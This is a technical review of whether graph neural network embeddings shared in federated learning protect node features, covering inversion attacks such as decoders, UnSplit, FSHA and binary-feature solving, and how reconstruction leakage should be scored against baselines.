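# Reconstructing node features from graph neural network embeddings: how far non-linear layers and neighbourhood aggregation protect them

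## What GNN embeddings are, who sees them, and why they are thought to be private

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a network, such as papers that cite one another or bank accounts that send one another money. For each node, it computes an embedding, a vector of numbers that depends on the node's own data and the data of nearby nodes. Another program then uses these vectors to classify the nodes or predict links between them. Organisations that each hold part of a network can train a GNN together by exchanging embeddings instead of customer records, and designers of such systems often treat this as a privacy protection in itself. How much it protects depends on how accurately a recipient can reconstruct the original data from the embeddings.

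*Provably Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses money laundering as its main example. Launderers can move money in a circle through accounts at several banks, so that no bank has a record of the whole circle. In the graph of all transfers, accounts are the nodes and transfers are the edges. Both banks record the time and amount of a transfer between them, but only an account's own bank holds its node features, which are the account's private data. The features of all N accounts form a matrix X, with one row per account, and the transfers form an adjacency matrix A, whose entry $A_{ij}$ is non-zero when money has moved between accounts i and j. Each bank has the rows of X for its own accounts and the entries of A that involve them.

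The banks have good reason to share information, because it can improve their detectors. Guo and colleagues simulated a network of 515,088 accounts and about 5.1 million transfers, split among four clients (the participants in joint training). They scored their detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. Clients that trained alone reached 0.44, those that pooled their model weights but no embeddings reached 0.54, and those that also exchanged embeddings reached 0.66. Naman and Simmhan (2024), in *Optimizing Federated Learning using Remote Embeddings for Graph Neural Networks*, report a similar gain on a Reddit graph divided among four clients, where training accuracy rose from 60% without the edges that cross between clients to 80% with some of the embeddings shared.

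### How a layer computes an embedding

A GNN works in layers. Every layer takes the current vector of each node and produces a new one by the rule

$$h_v^{(l)} = \phi\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \mathrm{AGG}\left(\{h_u^{(l-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right).$$

Here N(v) is the set of neighbours of node v, and $h^{(0)}$ is the row of raw features. AGG is the aggregation step, which sums or averages the neighbours' vectors. W is a weight matrix learned in training, and φ is a non-linear function, most often ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

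Suppose an account has two counterparties, one four years old with one card and the other two years old with three cards. Their feature vectors are (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average to (3, 2). Let W have the rows (1, −2) and (1, 1). Multiplying the average by W gives (−1, 5), and ReLU turns this into (0, 5). Someone who receives (0, 5) and knows W can tell that the average age and average number of cards add up to 5, and that the average age is at most twice the average number of cards. They cannot work out the exact averages, and even if they had them, they could not tell which pair of accounts produced them. Embeddings are thought to be private largely because ReLU and averaging discard information in this way.

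Three versions of the layer recur in the literature. With $d_v$ for the number of neighbours of v plus one, they are:

- GCN (graph convolutional network): $h_v = \phi\left(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} W h_u / \sqrt{d_v d_u}\right)$
- GraphSAGE, in its averaging form: $h_v = \phi\left(W \cdot \frac{1}{d_v}\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} h_u\right)$
- GIN (graph isomorphism network): $h_v = \phi\left(W\left((1+\varepsilon)h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\right)\right)$, where ε is a fixed or learned number

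On the right-hand side, h stands for the vectors from the previous layer. All three formulas include the node's own vector but weight it differently. GCN and GraphSAGE treat the node as one of its own neighbours, so its share shrinks as it gains neighbours. GIN gives it a weight of 1 + ε regardless of how many neighbours it has, though the sum of their vectors grows with their number. In *FedGCN*, Yao, Jin and colleagues (2022) write the GCN rule for all nodes at once as $H^{(l+1)} = \phi(A H^{(l)} W^{(l)})$, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. Multiplying by A mixes information between nodes, and multiplying by W mixes features.

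After one layer, an account's vector depends on its direct counterparties. The second layer combines vectors that already include information about those counterparties' own counterparties, and a network of L layers draws on everything within L steps, or hops. According to Yao and colleagues, two or three layers are usually enough to classify nodes. They also point out that in many social networks fewer than ten steps separate any two people, so a deep GNN would draw on nearly the whole graph.

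However, the vector that leaves a bank may come from a layer before the model's last. In Naman and Simmhan's design, a server stores the outputs of layers 1 to L − 1 for every shared node. For the common two-layer network, it stores only the first layer's output, which is the raw features after one aggregation, one multiplication and one application of φ.

### Who receives the vectors

In ordinary federated learning, each client trains a model on its own data and sends the updated weights, or the gradients that produce them, to a server, which averages them and returns the result. When a graph is divided between clients, they must also share node vectors. A bank, for example, cannot compute a customer's embedding without vectors for the accounts at other banks that the customer deals with. The survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) describes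 a standard procedure. At every layer, each client sends the server the current vectors for its boundary nodes, which are those linked to another client's nodes, and requests the vectors of the nodes at the other end of those links. The server stores the node embeddings and passes them on. In decentralised versions, the clients exchange them directly.

The number of embeddings exchanged can be large. Naman and Simmhan divided three public graphs into four parts each and found that 15 to 30% of the nodes had a neighbour at another client. For the largest graph, of products, an earlier system kept 768,000 vectors on its server, and they reduced this to 473,000. The exchange also repeats as the weights change. Guo and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps and communicated every 32, which makes about 940 rounds, although any one account's vector is sent in only a fraction of them. Over the course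 of training, a recipient therefore collects several versions of the same account's embedding.

In vertical federated learning, by contrast, the parties hold different data about the same people. For instance, two online shops may each have records of part of a customer's spending, while a lender knows who has defaulted. Each party turns its own columns of data into embeddings, and the party with the labels, here the lender, combines them to train the final predictor. The label holder therefore receives an embedding for every customer, whether or not the customer is on a boundary.

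Embeddings are also shared after training. *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that offers embeddings through a programming interface, where users submit node identifiers and receive the vectors. If a company releases the embeddings as a file instead, everyone who downloads it gets the vectors, and the company cannot limit the number of queries afterwards.

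### What the recipients know

Most of these designs assume an honest-but-curious attacker, a participant who follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. In Guo and colleagues' version, the attacker observes all messages between clients and knows which accounts' vectors were sent in each round. An honest-but-curious attacker may be white-box, meaning it knows the model's weights W, or black-box, meaning it can only query the model or look at its outputs.

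Wu and colleagues study a deliberately weak black-box attacker who can obtain embeddings, but has neither the features nor the weights, and wants to recover the graph's edges. This attacker model fits a user of an interface, and Wu and colleagues also apply it to two-party vertical federated learning.

In the systems of both Guo and colleagues and Naman and Simmhan, every client receives the current weights and the foreign embeddings as a normal part of training. A curious bank acting as a client is therefore a white-box attacker. It can also run its own customers' records through the network to get a matched pair of features and embeddings for each customer. These records are auxiliary data, meaning data the attacker already holds that resembles the target's. The embedding server in Naman and Simmhan's design may be a weaker attacker because a separate server can handle the weights, but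 the two servers may also share a machine.

### How the claim arose

The privacy claim began with Yao and colleagues, who noticed that the first layer of a GCN uses the raw features only as sums over neighbours, $\sum_j A_{ij} x_j$, and that these sums stay the same throughout training. Clients can therefore send them once, before training starts, and avoid most of the communication. Yao and colleagues also suggested that the accumulation "may itself preserve privacy if multiple nodes' information is aggregated". For example, a bank that receives the sum for ten accounts at other banks cannot tell from that sum alone what any one account contributed.

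That condition matters because the receiving bank knows its own customers' features and the entries of A for their transfers, so it can subtract their part of the total. If only one foreign account remains, the result is that account's feature vector times a known number, and dividing by that number recovers the vector exactly. Yao and colleagues concede this case and suggest dropping the lone neighbour, which should reduce the model's performance only slightly, or adding noise under differential privacy, a framework for choosing random noise so that the output depends only slightly on any one record.

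They also encrypt the exchange. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server add up numbers it cannot read, so the server never learns what each client sent. But the receiving client has to decrypt the total to use it in training. The encryption therefore protects the data from a curious server, but if the receiving bank is curious, the only protection is the number of accounts in the sum, unless someone adds noise.

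Several of the same researchers were later more cautious. In *FedGraph*, a software library that includes FedGCN, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) compress the features with a random projection before summing them. In one experiment, this reduces them from 1,433 numbers per node to as few as 100. They suggest encrypting the projection matrix too, to guard against "inversion attacks on the shared aggregated features", which try to recover the original features from the sums. This precaution makes sense only if the sums are vulnerable to such attacks.

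Naman and Simmhan apply the privacy claim to embeddings rather than totals. They object that FedGCN can leak private data because it sends aggregated features directly. They prefer the approach of an earlier system, EmbC-FGNN, which they describe as sharing only "anonymized embeddings". They argue that these embeddings are safe to share because they reveal nothing about a node's specific neighbours and "only represent an aggregated view".

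This argument has two weaknesses. First, the clients receive the foreign nodes' identifiers along with the embeddings, so the embeddings are anonymous only in that they come without the nodes' features. In the banking case, the recipient already knows the account number from the transfer. Second, the argument applies only to a node's neighbours, but GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN also feed the node's own features into its embedding.

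By 2026 the claim was widely accepted. Guo and colleagues write that aggregated embeddings are "generally considered less sensitive than raw features", citing FedGCN, but add in the same sentence that embeddings can still leak. They don't rely on the claim to protect their own system, but add calibrated noise and run a reconstruction test. FedGCN itself shares no embeddings, since its totals pass through neither W nor φ. In the 2022 FedGCN paper, Yao and colleagues criticise rival systems for exchanging neighbour features and the intermediate outputs of GNN layers, because revealing per-node information may violate privacy.

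### Three claims in one

The belief that embeddings are private combines the claims that the non-linear layer hides node features, that neighbourhood aggregation hides them, and that embeddings leak less than gradients. Each claim could be true without the others.

Naman and Simmhan's preference implies that the non-linear layer protects the features. An aggregated feature vector and a first-layer embedding differ only by W and φ, so if the first is leaky and the second is safe, W and φ must account for the difference. A fair test has to separate their effects, since W can lose information without φ. In their experiments on Cora, a network of 2,708 papers with 1,433 word features each, Yao and colleagues used a hidden layer of 16 numbers. A linear map from 1,433 numbers to 16 gives many different inputs the same output, whatever function comes after it. If a layer is as wide as its input,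 there is no such compression, and the protection has to come from φ.

The protection from aggregation depends on how many unknown vectors go into each sum. Cora has 5,429 edges, or about four neighbours per paper. With an average that low, papers with only one neighbour are probably not rare, and a sum over two or three papers with sparse word lists may not hide much either. A busy account at a large bank, with many payees, is better protected than an account with only one.

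Embeddings are compared with gradients to decide which a client should send. A gradient shows how a small change in each of the model's weights would alter the training error, and gradient inversion recovers training data from it. One argument for sending embeddings is that they are smaller. In the Cora network, an embedding from the hidden layer has 16 numbers, while the gradient for the first layer has 22,928. However, an embedding belongs to one identified node, whereas a gradient usually mixes information from many. Because of this mixing, Guo and colleagues argue that weights and gradients need relatively little noise, and they focus their privacy analysis on embeddings. Bourgerie and colleagues likewise consider vertical federated learning more exposed than the ordinary kind, because its participants exchange representations of individual samples and not only models or gradients.

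## How an inversion attack on embeddings is carried out

An attacker who receives an embedding can try to recover the features by searching for an input that produces the same vector, or by training a second network to map embeddings back to features. Both methods are simplest with the model's weights. Without them, the attacker has to build a substitute for the encoder, the network that computed the embeddings, or hope that the layer is simple enough to solve as a system of equations. Researchers developed most of these attacks on images and tables of customer records, and only a few have tried them on GNNs.

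### Searching for a matching input

The attacker starts with a guess x′, computes its embedding, and measures the distance to the embedding it received. From the weights it can calculate which small change to x′ would shrink that distance fastest. It makes the change and repeats the calculation until the distance stops falling. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, give a general objective for such searches, which with squared distance becomes

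$$\min_{x'} \; \|h(x') - h(x)\|^2 + \lambda R(x').$$

R is a penalty for implausible inputs, and λ sets its weight. For images, R might penalise sharp differences between adjacent pixels. For bank accounts, it might penalise negative ages. Gradient inversion uses the same kind of search but tries to match gradients instead of embeddings.

In the small layer from the earlier example, an attacker's search can find the wrong input or get stuck. W has the rows (1, −2) and (1, 1), the true average of the neighbours' vectors is (3, 2), and the embedding is (0, 5). An attacker who starts from (1, 1) gets the embedding (0, 2), at a squared distance of 9 from the target. A step of suitable size leads to (2.5, 2.5), which gives exactly the target embedding but is not the true average. With the same step size, a search from (4, 0) ends at (1.5, 3.5), which also matches exactly. A search from (−4, −1)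 never moves, because ReLU sets both outputs to zero and no small change to the input changes them.

Restarting from another point fixes the stalled search. It also helps with local minima, where every small change makes the match worse although a better match exists further away. But restarts cannot help the attacker choose between (2.5, 2.5), (1.5, 3.5) and the true (3, 2), because all three match perfectly. The attacker can favour one of them only by using R to add outside knowledge. Zhou and colleagues describe the search as ill-posed, meaning here that several inputs fit, and non-convex, which is why it can get stuck.

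Guo and colleagues run this attack on a GNN. They call it attribute inference, although it aims at the whole feature vector. Their attacker knows which client the target account belongs to, along with some of the nodes and connections at other clients, and solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \|h(x', B) - h(x, B)\|^2.$$

Here h is the output of the last layer, and B stands for the other nodes that enter the computation. The attacker has to fill in the features of those nodes, and if a neighbour's features are wrong, the search will distort x′ to compensate. The objective also has no penalty term to steer the search towards plausible accounts. Adding one would be an obvious way to strengthen the attack.

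Guo and colleagues' system adds another obstacle. The vector a client shares is a running average of embeddings from successive training steps, and each step samples at most 100 neighbours per hop, so even the true features would not reproduce that vector exactly.

An attacker without the weights can still search if it can submit its own feature vectors. It changes one feature slightly, sees how the output changes, and does the same for every other feature. On Cora, which has 1,433 word features, a single step of the search takes 1,434 queries. The interface that Wu and colleagues consider accepts only node identifiers, so it would not allow this attack.

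### Training a decoder

Instead of searching afresh for every target, the attacker can train a network that maps embeddings to features. It takes auxiliary records $x_i$, computes their embeddings, and fits a decoder g with weights θ by

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \|g_\theta(h(x_i)) - x_i\|^2.$$

The attacker then feeds the target's embedding to the decoder, which outputs the reconstruction. Zhou and colleagues point out that nearly all the work is in the training, since each reconstruction afterwards takes a single pass through the network.

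In *FedGraph-VASP*, Commey, Nkoom and colleagues (2026) use a decoder to test a money-laundering detector for cryptocurrency firms. The firms exchange 128-dimensional embeddings of boundary accounts, computed by a two-layer GraphSAGE network. The design relies on the network's non-linear layers and aggregation to keep the features private. The decoder, with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, partly recovered the raw features.

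A decoder learns from auxiliary records what kind of node tends to produce a given embedding, so it doesn't need the target's edges or its neighbours' features. A curious bank can use its own customers' data as the auxiliary records, and can make new pairs of features and embeddings whenever the encoder changes.

A decoder trained on squared error predicts an average when several inputs fit the same embedding. If half the auxiliary customers with a certain embedding have a mortgage and half do not, the decoder will output 0.5, even though each customer's true value is 0 or 1. It can also achieve a fair score by learning what typical customers look like and ignoring the embedding, so its error is hard to interpret without a baseline guess for comparison.

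The decoder's training pairs must also resemble the target data. A decoder that one bank trains on households may do badly on another bank's business accounts. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer, 2026), which trains decoders on public DNA sequences, adds that the attacker has to know which layer the vectors came from and how the model pooled them.

Some GNN decoders are meant to reconstruct the graph instead of the node features. *Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models* (2026) describes how Duddu and colleagues trained an encoder and decoder together on graphs from the same distribution as the target, then used the decoder to rebuild the target graph from its embeddings. Its objection is that a real attacker may not have the target's embeddings. This is a fair criticism of attacks on a published classifier, but in a system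 that exchanges embeddings, every recipient has them.

### Building a substitute encoder

In vertical federated learning, the party that holds the labels, called the active party, does not normally know the weights of the models that produce the embeddings it receives. Each of the other parties, called passive parties, runs a bottom model on its own features, and the active party runs a top model on the combined outputs. Split learning is the special case with one passive party, which holds all the features. The cut layer is the last layer that the passive party computes.

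UnSplit, an attack by Erdoğan and colleagues, needs only the architecture of the bottom model. The attacker makes a copy with random weights W̃ and a set of blank inputs X̃, then alternates between them. It holds the weights fixed while it adjusts the inputs to match the embeddings, and then holds the inputs fixed while it adjusts the weights. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *HashVFL*, write an attack of this kind as a pair of minimisations:

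$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \; \ell(f_{\tilde{\theta}}(\tilde{x}), f_\theta(x)) + L(\tilde{x}), \qquad \tilde{\theta} = \arg\min_{\tilde{\theta}} \; \ell(f_{\tilde{\theta}}(\tilde{x}), f_\theta(x)).$$

Here ℓ measures the mismatch and L is the penalty. In one proposed countermeasure, each party sends only the signs of its numbers, which discards their sizes.

Because the attacker can vary both the inputs and the weights, a change in one can offset a change in the other. Doubling the inputs and halving the weights, for example, gives the same product. Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024), in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, show that an attacker can therefore match the embeddings closely and still recover the wrong inputs. They ran UnSplit on images of handwritten digits, with a single layer on the client's side. When that layer was dense, meaning that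 every output depended on every input, the attack matched the embeddings almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 3 × 10⁻⁸, but the error in the images was 0.27 and the digits were unrecognisable. With a convolutional layer, which looks at small patches of the image, the embedding error was much higher, at 0.02, but the image error was only 0.05.

The comparison is limited because, on pictures of clothing, the convolutional model had a higher pixel error even though its reconstructions looked better, and Semenov and colleagues could not reproduce UnSplit's published results for deeper client models. Still, it shows that a close match in embedding space is poor evidence of a correct reconstruction. A GNN layer's weight matrix W is also dense, so someone who received GNN embeddings without the weights would face the same ambiguity, while a client that receives the weights does not.

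Auxiliary data helps the attacker. In the PCAT attack, the label holder trains a substitute bottom model on auxiliary records by connecting it to the real top model and adjusting the substitute until the predictions are correct. Because the top model was trained on the real bottom model's embeddings, a substitute that leads to correct predictions should produce similar embeddings. The label holder then trains a decoder to recover the substitute's inputs from its outputs, and applies the decoder to the real embeddings. SDAR, a later attack, adds two discriminators, which are networks that learn to tell two kinds of data apart. One is used to make the substitute's embeddings resemble the real ones, and the other to make the reconstructions resemble real records.

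*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), which introduced SDAR, tested SDAR and PCAT on a 20-layer image network cut at four depths. Both attacks did worse as the cut moved deeper, and PCAT's performance dropped dramatically. *CausShield* (2026) reports that earlier attacks also do worse at deeper cuts, and when the auxiliary data differs from the target's. Judged by depth, GNN embeddings are exposed, because a two-layer network of the kind Naman and Simmhan describe shares the output of its first layer.

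### Attacks that interfere with training

All the attacks so far are passive, meaning that the attacker is honest but curious. In an active attack, the label holder also sends false gradients. (The term "active party" refers only to holding the labels, and an active party can be an entirely passive attacker.)

The best-known active attack is the feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA). The attacker trains its own encoder and decoder on data similar to the target's, along with a discriminator that learns to distinguish its encoder's vectors from the client's. It then sends the client gradients that train the client's encoder to produce vectors the discriminator classifies as the attacker's. As training goes on, the client's embeddings become more like the attacker's, and the attacker's decoder begins to reconstruct the client's data from them. An active attacker can therefore push the client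 towards an encoder that is easy to invert, whereas a passive attacker has to invert whatever encoder the client learns.

Duanyi Yao, Songze Li and colleagues (2024) compared passive and active attacks on records of credit-card customers in *URVFL*. The attacker and the target each held half the features, and the attacker also had auxiliary records equal in number to a tenth of the training set. They scaled every feature to a variance of 1, so guessing the average for everyone gives a mean squared error of about 1. The passive attacks PCAT and SDAR had errors of 0.86 and 0.53. The active attacks had lower errors, 0.50 for FSHA and 0.42 for their own attack, URVFL.

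FSHA gained little over SDAR, the best passive attack, since the difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs. URVFL's error was about a fifth lower than SDAR's, a difference larger than that variation. However, the scores overstate what the embeddings alone reveal, because URVFL's decoder also uses the attacker's own half of the features and can exploit correlations between the two halves. On a second dataset of network traffic, the attacks scored between 1.33 and 2.30. Either they did worse than guessing the average, or the target records varied more than the records used to set the scale.

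These results also cast doubt on Semenov and colleagues' advice to use dense layers. In their image experiments, FSHA failed completely against a dense client model. But the credit-card models were also made of dense layers, and FSHA's error on them was about half that of guessing the average. The attacker's knowledge of half the features may explain part of the difference, but dense layers clearly can't be relied on as a defence.

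Clients can watch for false gradients. *LightSplit* (2026) treats passive reconstruction as the main practical threat because existing detectors catch deviations such as FSHA's. On the credit-card data, the SplitGuard detector raised FSHA's error from 0.50 to 0.79. But Duanyi Yao and colleagues report that URVFL performed equally well with or without the detectors they tried, so detectors alone don't justify ignoring active attackers. Commey and colleagues leave active attackers out of their analysis, and a test on an honestly trained encoder doesn't measure how much an attacker could extract by shaping the encoder first.

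### Solving for the features directly

If the layer has no non-linear function, an attacker who knows W can recover x exactly from z = Wx by solving linear equations, provided W has at least as many independent rows as x has features. Recovering x is harder when W is also secret. *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN training in Vertical Federated Learning* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) solves a special case of this problem.

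They began by proving that the general case is impossible. Let U be any rotation, so that $U^\top U = I$. If the passive party had held the features Ux and the weights $WU^\top$, it would have sent exactly the same vector:

$$(WU^\top)(Ux) = Wx = z.$$

Training does not distinguish the true features from a rotated copy, because ordinary gradient descent rotates every later update in the same way. There are infinitely many rotations, so a label holder that knows nothing about the features cannot recover them, even if it sends false gradients. This result does not apply to FSHA and URVFL, because they have auxiliary data. Semenov and colleagues showed that the proof also does not cover Adam and RMSprop, two common training methods, because both scale each weight's update separately and a rotation changes the scaling. Ye and colleagues had thought that it covered both methods.

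Knowing that a feature is binary can be enough to rule out the rotations. Suppose a shop has a yes-or-no feature and a numerical one for each of four customers: (1, 2), (0, 3), (1, 5) and (0, 1). It sends a lender the sum and the difference of the two, which are (3, −1), (3, −3), (6, −4) and (1, −1). The lender doesn't know how the shop computed these numbers, but it knows that some fixed combination of them, $a z_1 + b z_2$, must equal the yes-or-no feature for every customer. So it guesses the feature for the first two customers and solves for a and b:

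- The guess (1, 0) gives a = b = ½, which yields 1 and 0 for the other two customers.
- The guess (0, 1) yields 1 and ⅓, and ⅓ is not a valid answer.
- The guess (1, 1) yields 2 for the third customer, which is not valid either.

Only the first guess remains, and it gives the feature's value for all four customers. The lender still has to work out what the feature represents.

If the passive party has d features, the attacker guesses the values for d customers and checks the result on the rest, so it tries at most $2^d - 1$ patterns however many customers there are. For n customers, the running time is $O(nd \cdot 2^d)$. The method requires the layer to have at least d outputs. Ye and colleagues tested it on five public datasets in which the passive party held between 6 and 15 features. The attack recovered every binary feature with 100% accuracy, and it also worked on a categorical feature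 encoded as four binary columns.

They concluded that the attack is practical unless the number of features is extremely large, but they timed it only up to 28 features, on a rented machine with 32 virtual processors. Each additional feature roughly doubles the work, so 100 features would take more than 10²¹ times as long as 28. They also proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. Cora has far too many binary word features for this search, and the hidden layer in the FedGCN experiments is also too narrow for the method.

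With random noise, the equations no longer hold exactly, so a variant of the attack looks for the binary feature that fits them best. This takes about twice as long as the original attack. In tests, more noise lowered the accuracy of both this variant and the model that the parties were training.

More fundamentally, the method needs a linear layer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it fails once the passive party applies a non-linear function before sending its output, as a GNN layer does. An attacker who knows the weights can instead use brute force, running every combination of discrete features through the network and keeping those whose embeddings match. No choice of φ prevents this search, but the number of combinations doubles with each binary feature, and several may match.

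According to the survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* by Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), the first model inversion attack inferred patients' genetic markers from a model that calculated doses of the drug warfarin. The attacker knew each patient's other attributes and the model's output, tried every possible value of the marker, and picked the most probable one consistent with both.

Later work has found other attacks that succeed when W is secret, though only in special settings. Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, study logistic regression with a single passive feature. They show that an attacker who knows only the sign of each parameter can recover that feature perfectly, given enough predictions.

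Cryptographers have long studied the hidden subset sum problem, a close relative of the binary problem in which both the binary vectors and the numbers that multiply them are secret. They attack it with lattice reduction, which looks for short vectors in a regular grid of points instead of trying every pattern. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) uses lattice attacks against secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the participants' contributions. These attacks do not carry over directly to embeddings, because the hidden subset sum problem uses whole numbers modulo a known number, while embeddings are rounded decimals. *Breaking Privacy in Federated Clustering* (2025) adds that the classical attacks assume each binary entry is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Word features are mostly 0, so they do not fit that assumption.

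### What each attacker must know

A bank that trains a GNN with other banks is a white-box attacker with auxiliary data, so it can train a decoder straight away. It can also run a matching search if it guesses the neighbours it doesn't know. In the table, "no graph" marks attacks whose published tests used images or tables of records, and so involved no neighbours or edges.

| Attack | Weights | Neighbours' features | Edges | Auxiliary data | Query access |
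|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching search | Yes, unless it can query | Yes, or guesses | Yes, around the target | Optional, for the penalty | Only without the weights |
| Trained decoder | Yes, unless it can query or already has pairs | Not the target's | Not the target's | Yes | Only without weights or pairs |
| UnSplit | Architecture only | No graph | No graph | No | No |
| PCAT | No | No graph | No graph | Yes | No |
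| SDAR | Architecture only | No graph | No graph | Yes | No |
| FSHA and URVFL | No, but must control the gradients | No graph | No graph | Yes | No |
| Search for binary features with W secret | No | No graph | No graph | No, but must know that a feature is binary | No |
| Trying every discrete combination | Yes, unless it can query | Yes, or guesses | Yes, around the target | No, but must know the possible values | Only without the weights |

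## How resistance to inversion is measured

An inversion attack produces a guess x̂ at the true feature vector x, and a score measures how close x̂ is to x. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed attacks that reconstruct training images and found no consensus on how to evaluate them. Papers on GNNs also use different scores, and the same reconstruction can look like a failure under one score and a serious leak under another.

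### What each score rewards

For a node with d features, the mean squared error is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(\hat{x}_j - x_j)^2.$$

A perfect reconstruction has a squared error of 0. Because errors are squared, one large error raises the score more than several small ones. Errors in a balance measured in dollars will also outweigh errors in an age measured in years unless the tester rescales both. The score favours cautious guesses near the average.

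*Gradient Inversion Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses a normalised root error, $\|\hat{x} - x\| / \|x\|$, which divides the size of the error by the size of the true vector. A guess of all zeros always scores 1, so any reconstruction that scores above 1 is worse than guessing all zeros.

Cosine similarity, $\hat{x} \cdot x / (\|\hat{x}\|\,\|x\|)$, is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. It compares only the proportions among features, so a guess that doubles every feature of an account still scores 1.

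For binary features, the tester can round each guess to 0 or 1 and compute

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where TP counts the features correctly guessed as present, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. F1 gives no credit for features correctly guessed as absent.

The exact-match rate is the share of targets that the attacker recovers perfectly. It can differ sharply from scores that give partial credit. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) inverted an OpenAI model's embeddings of short instructions and recovered 24.5% of them exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. On the same texts, BERTScore, which compares words in context, was 95.1 out of 100. They caution that a high BERTScore does not show that an attacker recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details.

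### Why a blank guess scores so well on Cora

In the Cora citation network, each paper's features record which of 1,433 words it contains. Télécom Paris lists 49,216 word entries for the 2,708 papers, or about 18.2 words per paper. This means 1.27% of the feature matrix is non-zero, a figure that *LW-GCN* (2021) also gives. Predicting 0 for every entry, without using the embeddings, would be right on 98.7% of entries and have a mean squared error of 0.0127, so either measure alone could make this guess look like a very successful attack.

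The table compares three guesses for a paper with exactly 18 words.

| Guess | Entries right | Mean squared error | Normalised root error | Cosine similarity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 98.7% | 0.0126 | 1.00 | Undefined | 0 |
| 9 of the 18 words, no false ones | 99.4% | 0.0063 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| All 18 words and 19 false ones | 98.7% | 0.0133 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The last guess contains every word in the paper, yet its squared error is higher than that of the blank answer. Its F1 and cosine similarity are almost the same as those of the guess that contains half the words. For sparse binary features, squared error and the share of correct entries are poor measures of what an attacker has learned.

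Readers also can't compare these shares across datasets, because the baseline differs. Based on the densities in *LW-GCN*, guessing zero for every entry would be right about 99% of the time in CiteSeer, another citation network, but only 90% of the time in PubMed.

### Baseline guesses

A reconstruction is evidence of leakage only to the extent that it is more accurate than what the attacker could have guessed without the embedding. The simplest useful baseline is to guess each feature's mean, which on Cora is the share of papers that contain a given word. R² compares the attack with this baseline. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the attack's squared error to the squared error of guessing the mean. Commey and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.58 for their decoder, which is hard to interpret alone, and an R² of 0.32, which means that the decoder removed about a third of the error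 left by guessing the mean.

An attacker may also know a node's label or its neighbours. According to *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), 61.8% of the Cora papers labelled "reinforcement learning" contain those two words, and 42.3% of all the papers have words from their label among their features. A decoder could get these words right just by inferring the topic, which a classifier's embeddings should reveal. An attacker that already holds the labels, as the lender does in vertical federated learning, would learn nothing new from this. Connected nodes also tend to resemble each other, so averaging the features of known neighbours gives another simple guess.

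A harder baseline to beat is the auxiliary record closest to the target. It is harder because the tester finds that record by comparing candidates with the target itself, which a real attacker cannot do. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) uses this baseline to judge an attacker who knows every training image except one and tries to recover that one from the model's weights. The closest known image had an average squared error of 0.0232 on handwritten digits and 0.0291 on small photographs. The attack's reconstructions had errors of 0.0089 and 0.0049, so the attack must have extracted something specific to the missing image.

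On sparse data, however, even the closest record can be a weak baseline. If two Cora papers have 18 words each, they must share more than nine for one to predict the other with less squared error than an all-zero vector would. Cora also contains 32 duplicated papers, and if a target's copy is in the auxiliary data, the closest record is a perfect match. A tester should remove the duplicates and compare the attack with whichever baseline does best.

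### The same attacker without the embedding

The most direct control is to run the same attacker with the same auxiliary data but without the embedding. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, made this kind of comparison for attacks that use a trained model to infer one sensitive attribute. On Texas hospital records, always guessing the most common ethnicity was right 72% of the time, while two published attacks were right 58% and 60% of the time.

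The experiments also varied how much the attacker knew. The task was to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 auxiliary records, an attacker without the model was correct on 62% of its picks and a white-box attacker on 64%, a difference well within the variation between runs. With 50 records, the figures were 24% and 50%. Since the benefit of access to the model depended so heavily on what the attacker already had, a claim about leakage has to specify the auxiliary data.

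In *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) applied the control to embeddings to test whether a sentence embedding can reveal facts that the embedding model saw in training but that are missing from the sentence. They took Wikipedia sentences from the models' training data and used a language model to replace the names, places and organisations with placeholders. The language model also wrote a false version of each sentence with different names. For example, a general born in Heidenheim became a man called Karl born in Munich.

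The researchers embedded only the masked sentence. To attack the embeddings, they used a GPT-2 model trained on unrelated chat dialogues to turn embeddings into text. They measured how probable the true and false names were under this model, with and without the embedding, for two embedding models and two ways of generating the masks.

Without the embedding, the average log-likelihoods of the true and false names differed by −1% to 2%. With it, the true names scored 25 to 34% higher. When the researchers averaged over whole sentences, the true version scored 5 to 9% higher with the embedding and 7 to 13% higher without it. A tester who scored only whole sentences, and only with the embedding, would have mistaken the attacker's own preference for a leak.

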